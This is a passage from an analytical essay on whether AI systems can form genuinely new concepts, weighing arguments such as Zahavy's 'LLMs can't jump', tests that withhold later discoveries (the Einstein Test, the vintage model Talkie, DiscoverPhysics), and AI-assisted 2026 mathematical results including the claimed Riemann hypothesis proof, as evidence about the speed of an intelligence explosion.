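Two of the researchers behind that study, James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, concluded more broadly with Benjamin Bratton that it is almost certainly wrong to imagine the intelligence explosion as one mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. They expect growth "like a city", with billions of people and even more AI agents. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy, and they consider that system more intelligent than the scribe.

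This conclusion is about the form of an intelligence explosion, and Evans and colleagues do not estimate its speed. Two things they describe could slow it down. They expect people to remain involved, and waiting for human decisions takes time. They also say that large numbers of agents will need institutions, such as courts and markets, to manage conflict and check one another, and human institutions of this kind took centuries to develop.

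Other parts of the account suggest a faster process. Groups of copied agents can form and dissolve as needed, while a human research group takes months to assemble. Agents could also start with the rules of existing institutions and test variations in simulation. The number of agents could grow quickly too. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the last decade's trends in chips, investment and algorithms continued for another decade, effective computing power would grow about ten-billion-fold. For each AI that can run today, that would be enough to run more copies than there are people. They treat large groups of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence that could all happen at once, so a social explosion could also include self-improving models.

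A social intelligence explosion would therefore involve many agents, but it would not necessarily be slow. It would be slow if its speed depended on human participation or on building institutions. If it depended on neither, the cultural-accumulation argument would be an account of how a fast takeoff might work rather than a reason to doubt one.

### Fixed rules and cheap tests

The programs that succeeded had two advantages. People had fixed the rules of the problem in advance, and each program had a verifier that could check, with little computation, whether an idea worked. AlphaZero could check who had won a game, Eurisko could simulate a battle, and DreamCoder could run a program and compare its output with the right answer. AM had only its own ratings of what was interesting, and it stalled.

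When a method needs millions of trials, its speed depends heavily on how long each trial takes. Such a method can form concepts faster than people did in chess and still be too slow for chemistry. AlphaZero completed about 1,360 games of chess a second during training. If each game had instead been an experiment that took a day, and 5,000 laboratories had worked in parallel, the same training would have lasted 24 years.

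So premise 2 is false as a claim about all concepts. AlphaZero formed concepts within hours, without a community, that were useful, teachable and new to the best players. It also learned distinctions that nobody had drawn, from results rather than text, which counts against the strongest form of the abstraction barrier. But these were concepts for getting better at a task that someone else had defined. Physicists who worked towards the concept of momentum were given no rules, and had to decide which quantities to measure before they could test anything. AI research is somewhere in between. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but it is harder to measure whether a new idea of what models should learn is good.

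Chess came from the kind of long social process that premise 2 describes. Players changed the rules over centuries until they had a game worth studying. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, later used AlphaZero to explore nine variants of chess, such as one without castling. AlphaZero taught itself to play each variant at a very high level, but people had thought of the variants and judged which ones made for interesting games.

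## Tests that withhold later discoveries from AI

AlphaZero formed its concepts in games whose rules people had fixed. Language models have a different advantage, because their training data describes nearly every discovery that anyone might ask them to make. This makes their abilities hard to judge, since a model that explains how gravity bends light may just be repeating a textbook. To test whether a model can take a conceptual step on its own, researchers have to keep the step out of its training data or invent a world in which nobody has taken it.

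### The claim that language models cannot jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models would fail such a test. The argument uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Peirce illustrated them with a bag of beans:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so these beans are white.
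- Induction finds a rule from cases. These beans are from the bag and are white, so all the beans in the bag are probably white.
- Abduction guesses an explanation. All the beans in the bag are white, and the beans on the table are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

In Zahavy's view, language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but their structure prevents the kind of abduction that produces a new theory. The dispute is only about guessing new rules, because models can already reason from a known rule and a result to a likely cause, which is also abduction in Peirce's sense. A model does this when it reads an error message and guesses which line of a program caused it.

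The main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and the argument proceeds by elimination. Induction can't explain the discovery, because Newton's theory already fit almost all the observations. Newton had used pendulums to show that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later improved this to one part in a billion. The only known discrepancy was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A program that learned by reducing its errors would have had hardly any errors to reduce. Deduction can't explain it either, because deduction starts from axioms, and the axioms of general relativity were new.

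In 1907 Einstein had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that someone falling off a roof would feel no gravity. Likewise, a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see objects drop to the floor just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, at least within a small region. According to Zahavy, Einstein reached this idea by simulating physical sensations he had no words for, which a system that only handles text cannot do. Zahavy proposes training AI in simulated worlds that it can act on. For example, the AI would need to be able to cut a lift's cable and see what happens, not just watch videos of a lift.

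Zahavy thinks AI might have managed the rest of the work. From 1912 Einstein collaborated with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who found a measure of curvature nearly identical to the one in the final theory. They dropped it because they wrongly believed it did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak, and Einstein did not publish the correct equations until November 1915. A model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive those equations and catch a mistaken assumption like this one. If so, the obstacle for AI would have been the one idea Einstein had in 1907, and a machine could have sped up most of the work he did over the next eight years.

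### Does a new theory need a body?

Einstein could have reached the first half of his idea by arithmetic. If a man and his hammer both fall with acceleration *g*, the hammer's acceleration relative to the man is

*g* − *g* = 0

so it floats beside him. Anyone who has read Galileo can work this out without imagining how it feels. The new step was to treat the floating as a law of nature and not as a coincidence. Imagining the fall may have helped Einstein to see that the coincidence was important, but it is not obvious that a body was the only possible source of that judgement.

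*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two earlier replies to Zahavy. Farmer proposes that some abduction is recognising that two things people have described separately are the same, which a diagram or an equation can reveal. Einstein's idea may be an example, since it treats the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on as the same. Zheng-Xin observes that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory and treating gravity as the effect of a massless particle.

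No one could have derived the theory Feynman's way in 1907, because quantum field theory did not exist yet. Feynman also knew which equations he was aiming for. But his derivation does suggest that the concepts someone starts with can determine whether reaching a theory takes a large conceptual leap or only a long calculation.

Balani and Panda add a counterexample of their own. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges radiation energy only in fixed units of size

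*E* = *h*ν

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and *h* is a constant. No bodily experience suggested this. In their account, classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy, and Planck changed the axioms because nobody could accept that result, although no data pointed to the answer. The real history gives data a larger part. In October 1900, new measurements of heat radiation contradicted the formula Planck then favoured. He found another that fitted them, and only afterwards looked for assumptions from which it would follow. The example still counts against the claim about bodies, because Planck worked from measurements and equations.

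Particle physics has examples with even less connection to the senses. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reviews eight concepts that went into the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, and concludes that four of them came from problems inside the theory, while the experiments came years or decades later. One was the "colour" of quarks. A particle called the Δ++ seemed to contain three identical quarks in the same state, which quantum theory forbids, so physicists proposed that quarks have another property, in which the three could differ.

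Balani and Panda suggest that models lack a penalty for being wrong. A language model with fixed weights loses nothing by keeping a false rule. They cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% while a measure of uncertainty in its output barely changed. The lack of a penalty may well explain why a model fails to detect problems with its own theory. But they think the penalty has to be physical, which seems too strong. AlphaZero's only penalty was losing simulated games, and that was enough to make it revise its judgements.

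So the argument that models can't jump because they lack a body is weak, but that doesn't show that they can. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI examples of the first two, such as weather prediction and a formula for the concentration of dark matter. They put a question mark under new frameworks, where the human examples include calculus. They attribute the recent emphasis on prediction to incentives and practical choices, since predictors bring quick rewards. The lack of an AI example of a new framework could therefore mean that few people have tried to produce one, or that AI can't.

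### Recognising a famous discovery

A small experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* illustrates why tests on well-known discoveries are hard to interpret. The researchers gave pairs of competing explanations to a language model with 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. The model had to pick the explanation in each pair that was a "reinterpretation", meaning one that kept a theory's predictions but needed less structure. Einstein's special relativity, for instance, kept Hendrik Lorentz's formulas for bodies moving through the ether, a supposed medium for light, but did without the ether.

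The researchers used three historical cases and two they had made up. They presented each case in three versions: one with its real names, one with all the names disguised, and one without the names or the statistics on how well each theory fitted the data. They ran each version 12 times, and guessing would score 50%.

| Case | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
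| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that on these cases the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging it. The model still got relativity right in disguise because the formula contains the factor (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable whatever letters are used. Excluding relativity, the model got 17 of 48 disguised trials right (35%).

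Recall can't be the whole explanation, because the model also scored 83% on the named versions of the two invented cases, which it can't have read about. Meaningful names may have helped it work out what each quantity was for, as they help human readers. The researchers tested one small model and don't claim that their result extends beyond these five cases. The result is a good reason to distrust successes on famous episodes, but weak evidence that models can't judge theories. The relativity case also shows that a model can recognise a discovery without being given its name.

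### Where to stop the text

The most direct way to stop a model from recalling a discovery is to train it only on text from before that discovery. In the Einstein Test, proposed in 2026, developers first submit their system's design and training method. A committee of experts then picks a breakthrough without telling the developers, and assembles a dataset of everything people knew beforehand. The testers describe the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, without pointing to the clues that turned out to matter. A team acts as the system's research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that scientists of the period could have done, the team supplies the result, and if it designs a new one, the team must get it carried out.

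The last step improves on handing over old books because the system can ask for missing evidence, so a failure would be harder to blame on a shortage of data. But the system's answer must be equivalent to the historical discovery or go beyond it, so Einstein's own theory of 1913, which had the wrong equations, would have failed. Choosing the problem also gives the system a hint. If it learns that experts consider the behaviour of light worth explaining, it doesn't have to notice that itself.

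Hassabis's test, in which an AI has to find general relativity, stops the text at 1911. The date is odd if the aim is to test the jump, because Einstein had published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907. A model with good coverage of the physics literature up to 1911 would have read his happiest thought and would only need to do the part that Zahavy thinks AI could already manage. Different cutoffs test different steps:

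| Text stops at the end of | Already in the literature | Still to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Maxwell's equations, Mercury's drift, failed attempts to detect the ether | Quanta, special relativity, general relativity |
| 1906 | Planck's quanta, special relativity | The equivalence of gravity and acceleration, curved spacetime |
| 1911 | The equivalence of gravity and acceleration, four-dimensional spacetime | Gravity as curvature, the final equations |
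| 1930 | All of the above | The neutron, nuclear fission, Turing's theory of computation |

The language of the training text matters as well as its cutoff date. Einstein published in German, so a model trained only on English text up to 1911 might have missed his idea. It would also have missed much of the best physics of the period, so its failure would be weaker evidence against AI's ability to form new concepts.

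### Removing one concept

Benson-Tilsen's test would remove everything about angular momentum from modern text but keep the discussions of ordinary momentum and rotation. Researchers would then give the model some examples and time to think, and see whether it could correctly answer questions about angular momentum.

This has a large advantage over a cutoff date, which excludes everything written after it. The model could learn from nearly all the text that today's best models use, so it could be about as capable as they are.

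The difficulty is deciding what else must go. Suppose that the researchers delete every sentence containing the words "angular momentum" but keep this one: when you shorten the string of a circling ball to half its length, the ball moves twice as fast and goes round four times as often. The sentence implies that distance times speed stays the same, because

½*r* × 2*v* = *rv*

and multiplying by the ball's mass gives its angular momentum. A model that learned to predict many such sentences would have most of the concept already. The same is true of Kepler's law of equal areas, the cross product, gyroscopes, the spin of electrons and the code of video games that simulate spinning objects. If the researchers leave these in, a success may only show that the model put the pieces together. If they take them all out, they remove much of the evidence that anyone would need to form the concept, and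 a failure shows little.

A cutoff date avoids the choice of what to remove, since everything written later goes and everything earlier stays. It also allows a comparison with history, because the model learns only from text written before that date. A partial solution for the removal test would be to train models on several versions of the text, each with more removed than the last, and see when they stop recovering the concept. That would measure how far a model can go beyond its text, though each version would need its own expensive training run.

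### Models trained on old text

People have begun to train language models only on text from before a chosen date. Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis has about 3.3 billion parameters and uses text from before 1900, which predates both quantum theory and relativity. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger "vintage" language model. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. The sources include books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

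*Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) lists some of the questions the project aims to answer. One is how surprising later events are to a model that has read nothing written after 1930. Another is whether such a model can write programs in Python, a language from 1991, after seeing a few examples. A third is Hassabis's question about general relativity, but Talkie can't be used to test that because the theory was published in 1915. A suitable test for Talkie would be a discovery from later in the 1930s, such as nuclear fission.

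Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Modern text can slip into the training data, for example if a library has recorded the wrong date for a book. Later knowledge can also enter when the raw model is trained to answer questions. Levine and colleagues started this training with old material that has a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers, and trained Talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Willison reports that after this process a smaller version answered in the style of internet lists. The team hopes eventually to use vintage models as the judges. Until then, if a modern idea appears in Talkie's answers, we can't be sure that Talkie formed it independently.

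If Talkie fails to make a discovery, that will say little about the best current systems. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter per token. For Talkie that gives

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²²

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, from 2023, is about a thousand times larger. Talkie also lacks the long trial-and-error training on mathematics and programming that recent models receive, which would be hard to reproduce with problems from before 1931. When Willison asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a modern image format, Talkie replied that someone had made such a picture in 1860, and added that people sometimes see pelicans fishing on horseback along the Rhine. Because Talkie makes such basic errors, it is not yet a fair test of what a machine could do with the physics known before 1931.

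More computing power would solve only part of the problem, because far too little text survives from before Newton to train a modern model. Anyone running the pre-Newtonian thought experiment would have to add artificial text, probably written by a modern model, which would bring back the problem of leakage.

### Discovering the laws of invented worlds

Researchers can avoid both recall and the shortage of old text by testing AI on made-up physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes 22 simulated worlds built with laws that differ from ours. In some, gravity fades with distance in an unfamiliar way. Others have invisible particles, an extra dimension, or a force that periodically changes from attraction to repulsion.

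An AI agent chooses where to place test particles and how fast they start, and receives their later positions with some random error added. After several rounds of experiments, it has to explain the world's laws in words and write a program that predicts how new particles will move. It passes if its predictions are accurate and another model, following a guide that people wrote, gives its explanation at least 9 points out of 10. The researchers keep half the worlds secret, so that the answers don't end up in future training data. The share of worlds that some of the models passed was:

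| Model | In one attempt | In at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 0% |

Both leading models ran at default settings, and both companies have since released stronger ones, so the scores are a lower limit on what AI can do. In the last row, a modern model about the size of Talkie didn't pass a single world, even though it was trained on plenty of modern physics. So if a vintage model of that size fails to discover a law, its size is enough to explain the failure.

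Models that predicted well did not always explain well. GPT-5.5 predicted the particles' movements more accurately than Opus 4.7, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds, while Opus 4.7's were still improving at sixteen. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Astronomers made a similar choice when they proposed the planet Vulcan instead of questioning Newton's theory.

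The strongest models failed most often in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible matter or three kinds of particle. Wiemann and colleagues attribute failure mainly to too little experimenting. In one example, the agent didn't measure at enough different times to detect that the force was changing. These results support Zahavy less than they first appear to. Proposing an unseen cause for a strange movement is abduction, but the models' training data already included the concept of dark matter.

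The successes are equally limited evidence of whether AI can form new concepts. People designed the worlds from ideas physicists already have, so a model can pass by choosing the right known concept and checking it carefully. DiscoverPhysics tests a large part of what scientists do, but an AI could score 100% without forming a concept that wasn't in its training text.

### Giving up the obvious answer

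In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) try to define a jump precisely enough to measure it. They divide it into four steps: finding the default way to complete some partial data, replacing that default when it breaks the rules, checking the replacement against later observations, and building further jumps on top. They measure the second step, using problems they call "jump instances".

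In the simplest problem, a hidden set lies between an input and an output. One of its members comes from the input, and every member leads to the same output. The obvious guess is that the set has just that one member. Then the researchers add conditions:

1. There is an operation that rearranges the set but leaves the member from the input in place.
2. Doing the operation twice puts everything back.
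3. The operation does move something.
4. The set has at most three members.

The operation has to move something, and it can't move the member from the input. Doing the operation twice undoes it, so the members that move must swap places in pairs. There must therefore be at least two more members, and the limit of three allows no others. The correct answer contains two members for which the original data gave no evidence.

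Larger problems link several hidden sets in a chain. The researchers used category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them, to define the default answers and to prove that each problem had only one correct solution, apart from the choice of names. They also ran each problem without the extra conditions to check whether the model would give the default. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together gave the default in 106 of 108 trials. With the conditions added, the three models found the correct answer in 159 of 162. Across all fourteen models, the forbidden default appeared once in 13,300 answers.

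Writing out reasoning before answering seemed to matter more than model size. The gpt-oss-20b model, which does this, solved 97% of the basic chain problems, while the much larger Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, which do not, got almost everything wrong.

These results refute the idea that language models can only give the answer that comes most naturally. They weaken Zahavy's argument less, because the solution above can be deduced from the conditions, and he accepts that models can deduce. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the conditions and the form of the answer. Einstein had to decide for himself which conditions a theory of gravity should meet. The results for gpt-oss-20b fit this distinction. The model nearly always succeeded when the researchers stated the conditions, but it never passed a world in DiscoverPhysics, where it had to find out for itself what needed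 explaining.

### Evidence for and against the abstraction barrier

The best evidence about the abstraction barrier would come from a model that is about as capable as today's leading ones but has never seen a particular concept. Strong evidence against the barrier would be the model introducing the concept, using it to predict something it had not been told, and doing this for several concepts researchers had chosen in advance. A single success would be weaker evidence, because people who know the later history can easily run many prompts and pick the answer that sounds like Planck.

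Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, analyse the balance of good and bad guesses for new facts, such as the formula of a material that researchers reported after a model's training ended. If a fraction γ of a model's plausible guesses are true, it makes

γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for every error. When γ is 10%, that is one discovery for every nine errors. Their work is about facts and not concepts, but the same accounting applies. Someone who reports that a model trained on Victorian text came up with quanta should also report how often it came up with something else, and whether it had any way of telling which proposal was right.

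Failure would be evidence for the barrier only if the researchers could rule out other causes. They should check that the model had the relevant observations and could learn the missing concept quickly from a textbook chapter. If it could use the concept once taught but not discover it, a lack of general ability would be a poor explanation. They could also test a series of models. If success with withheld concepts stayed near zero while other abilities grew, the training method would be the likely cause. In DiscoverPhysics, which tests a related skill, the pass rate instead rose from 0.9% with GPT-5.4 to 21.7% with its successor.

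If a model failed, researchers could then let it learn from its own experiments and test it again on other withheld concepts. If it now succeeded, the barrier would be real only for models that learn from text alone, and experiments would be a way past it. Researchers should also record how long each success took. The Einstein Test leaves time limits to be settled later, but an AI that took decades to rediscover general relativity would not contribute to a fast takeoff.

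## New proofs and new concepts in the mathematics of 2026

The answer to an unsolved problem can't be in a model's training text, because nobody has written it down. Some of the best test problems come from mathematics, because its main concepts took centuries to form and a computer can check a solution however strange it looks. In 2026 AI systems solved several problems that people had worked on for generations. It is harder to tell which solutions contain a new concept.

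### Four kinds of achievement

A counterexample refutes a general claim with a single object. Leonhard Euler thought that a fifth power could never be the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can check this without learning a new idea.

A proof from known ideas combines concepts and methods that mathematicians already use. A new definition gives them a concept that they then adopt, as nineteenth-century algebraists adopted "group" for any set of operations that one can combine and undo. A new theory, such as calculus, is a body of definitions and theorems that lets people ask questions they could not have asked before.

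A counterexample can be harder to find than a good definition, so these kinds are not ranked by difficulty. They also overlap, because a device invented for one proof becomes a shared concept if others start using it elsewhere.

Some impressive work of 2026 is none of the four. Anthropic published an AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of it with the original papers. The proof shows great skill with existing concepts, but it follows the strategy Andrew Wiles used for the first proof in the 1990s, and some of its intermediate results are narrower than the published ones.

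### Two counterexamples

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A fine square grid does well. If neighbouring points are 1/√65 apart, then every point far from the edge has 16 partners at a distance of exactly one unit, because

65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7²

Other spacings give more partners, but the number of partners grows very slowly as the grid gets larger. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed δ above zero, he expected the number of pairs to stay below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Because the conjecture is about what happens as *n* grows without limit, no single arrangement could disprove it, and the model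 had to give a general argument as well as a construction.

The other counterexample concerns polynomial maps, which move points according to polynomial formulas. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere, and a second polynomial map undoes it by sending (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, is that a polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

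The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. To verify it, one calculates the map's Jacobian determinant and gives two points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients between them, so even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, a brute-force search would have about 10¹⁷² maps to try. Something must have narrowed the search, but a good sense of where to look is not yet a concept that other people can use.

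These results mainly affect premise 4, which says that self-improvement needs new concepts. People already had the concepts needed to state and check the answer to the Jacobian question, even though both questions had been open for about eighty years and one might reasonably have guessed that they needed a new theory. Genewein and colleagues could class both results as exploration of an existing space.

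### Fluids and algorithms

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's September solution, which took its agents about a hundred agent-years, shows that this can happen under a smooth outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger result on 20 November. Their heavily AI-assisted proof shows that the fluid can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

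Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The origin of the method matters for premise 3. If the agents found it themselves, they went from question to answer in 88 hours. If it came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the 88 hours show only how fast machines can carry out an idea someone else has already formed.

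In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. The usual method takes about *n*² steps, and the new one takes about *n*^1.9992. For APSP, the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

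The saving has no practical value. Constant factors aside, it is about 1% for a list of a million numbers, and halving the work would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. But computer scientists had assumed that the exponents could not fall below 2 and 3, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. The result also bears on premise 4, because an AI would need better algorithms, among other things, to improve itself. Here a model found an algorithm that specialists had thought impossible, though it would not make any AI noticeably faster.

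OpenAI also released a large batch of results that month. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and reports that three papers have since been dropped from the release because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. For those results, people contributed little beyond the question, but someone who names the problem in a prompt has already decided what is worth working on.

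### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself has no finite value. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, each *s* at which the function is zero adds a ripple to the count of primes. According to the hypothesis, all these zeros have real part ½, which keeps the ripples about as small as they could be. The standard estimate for the number of primes below *x* is then never wrong by much more than √*x*. Below a trillion, for example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the estimate is off by about 38,000.

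On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

One of the ideas behind it is much older. In the 1850s Pafnuty Chebyshev estimated the number of primes by comparing the size of a whole number with what divides it. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20, for instance, and every prime between 10 and 20 divides this number:

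184,756 = 4 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19

The number of choices is less than 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. A positive whole number is at least as large as the product of the different primes that divide it, so this bound limits how many primes there can be between 10 and 20.

The new proof makes a similar comparison with a determinant, a number that measures the volume spanned by a set of vectors. The vectors are automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry. Alpöge and Claude built them with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a form with one kind of symmetry into a form with another. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, sets out the comparison. Let *R* be a weighted count of certain primes minus its expected value, and let *m* be the number of lifts in the chain. Slightly simplified, and on a logarithmic scale, the argument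 is:

1. Each lift makes the forms smaller if *R* is large, so the volume per dimension is at most *A* − *mR* + *L*. Here *A* is an enormous main term and *L* is an error.
2. Divisibility keeps the volume from being too small, just as a nonzero whole number cannot be smaller than 1. It is at least *A* − 3*L* − 2*I*, where *I* is another error.
3. The lower bound cannot exceed the upper one, so *A* − 3*L* − 2*I* ≤ *A* − *mR* + *L*, which gives *mR* ≤ 4*L* + 2*I*.

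The main term cancels, so nobody has to calculate it. The errors are small enough to put a tight upper limit on *R*. A zero away from the line would push *R* above that limit again and again, so there is no such zero.

### What was old and what was new

Nearly all the tools already existed. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds related to Iwasawa theory, all of which number theorists developed in the twentieth century. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's judgement that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Liu's own account, about 700 pages long, relies on published results for everything it does not prove. This strongly supports premise 1, because neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made any progress without that earlier work.

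The plan was also partly old. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof of a similar hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. He built a function that vanishes many times over at every point on the curve. The number of zeros such a function can have is limited, which limits the number of points on the curve. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times over. The main new idea was to use the chain of theta lifts as a substitute, with each lift serving as one extra zero.

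By Alpöge's account, he thought of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude towards the right version of the full problem. Claude handled much of the technical mathematics, including areas that he did not know well. It also suggested making the chain about √*x* lifts long, which astonished him. This was a good guess about a structure nobody had described. Zahavy doubts that language models can make such guesses, although Claude had Stepanov's argument as a template. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge's summary that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The two had worked together for months, and went from the first determinant of this kind to the finished Lean proof in about six weeks.

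Nothing in the proof is a new concept in the strict sense. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so every object in the proof can be defined, at whatever length, from concepts that Lean already had. The same is true of almost every definition that mathematicians have made in the last hundred years, so a more useful test for mathematics is whether other people find the idea worth using again.

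### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The original proof was too long for anyone to read. In the following week, volunteers and then a team at Anthropic shortened it. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, and Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, give these lengths:

| Version | All lines | Code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17.5 million | not given |
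| After trimming by the Lean community, 26 November | 13.7 million | not given |
| Anthropic's readable edition, 25 November | 478,000 | about 300,000 |
| Anthropic's compact edition, 25 November | 113,000 | about 76,000 |

Jay reports that an automatic search for code that the final theorems never use could remove only about 8% of the proof, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Other edits brought the reduction to about a fifth. The proof became much shorter only when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote it with Claude.

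Jay also reports that the final argument made up 6.6% of the original, while the rest built tools that Lean's library lacked. That 6.6% is over a million lines, about fifteen times the length of the entire compact edition, so the rewriting must have shortened the argument as well as the tools.

Sernau's team kept the theorems and the main construction. Rubinstein calls the result a rewriting of the original, and Liu calls it a shorter arrangement of Alpöge's construction. Shortening a proof this much usually requires finding general statements that replace many special cases. DreamCoder did the same when it named pieces of code that its programs shared. The team probably formed useful new units in that modest sense, but nobody who has described the short version reports a new idea about why the hypothesis is true.

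Dehaye, a mathematician who had been working on a different shortening, noticed that progress then stalled. The community merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the readable edition stayed at about 480,000 lines. Dehaye thinks further progress needs a bigger conceptual step. Two days of little progress is weak evidence for that, and Dehaye has a rival approach to promote, but we would expect this pattern if rewriting had reached its limit and the next reduction needed a new concept.

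### Who uses the new method

On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom Math extended the chain of lifts to the zeta functions of many larger number systems, such as the one formed by adding √2 to the fractions (*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, 2026). Liu released a similar result the same day. According to Liu, both proofs take determinants of theta lifts, but they reach the general case in quite different ways.

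The method is arguably a concept, because other people can reuse it. It is new in the looser sense, and other people used it to prove new theorems within days. It is not yet a generally adopted definition, and certainly not a new theory. Liu also had help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with drafting, reasoning and checking, so AI partly explains how quickly the method was taken up. This makes the example more relevant to premise 3, because taking up and extending an idea is one of the social processes in question.

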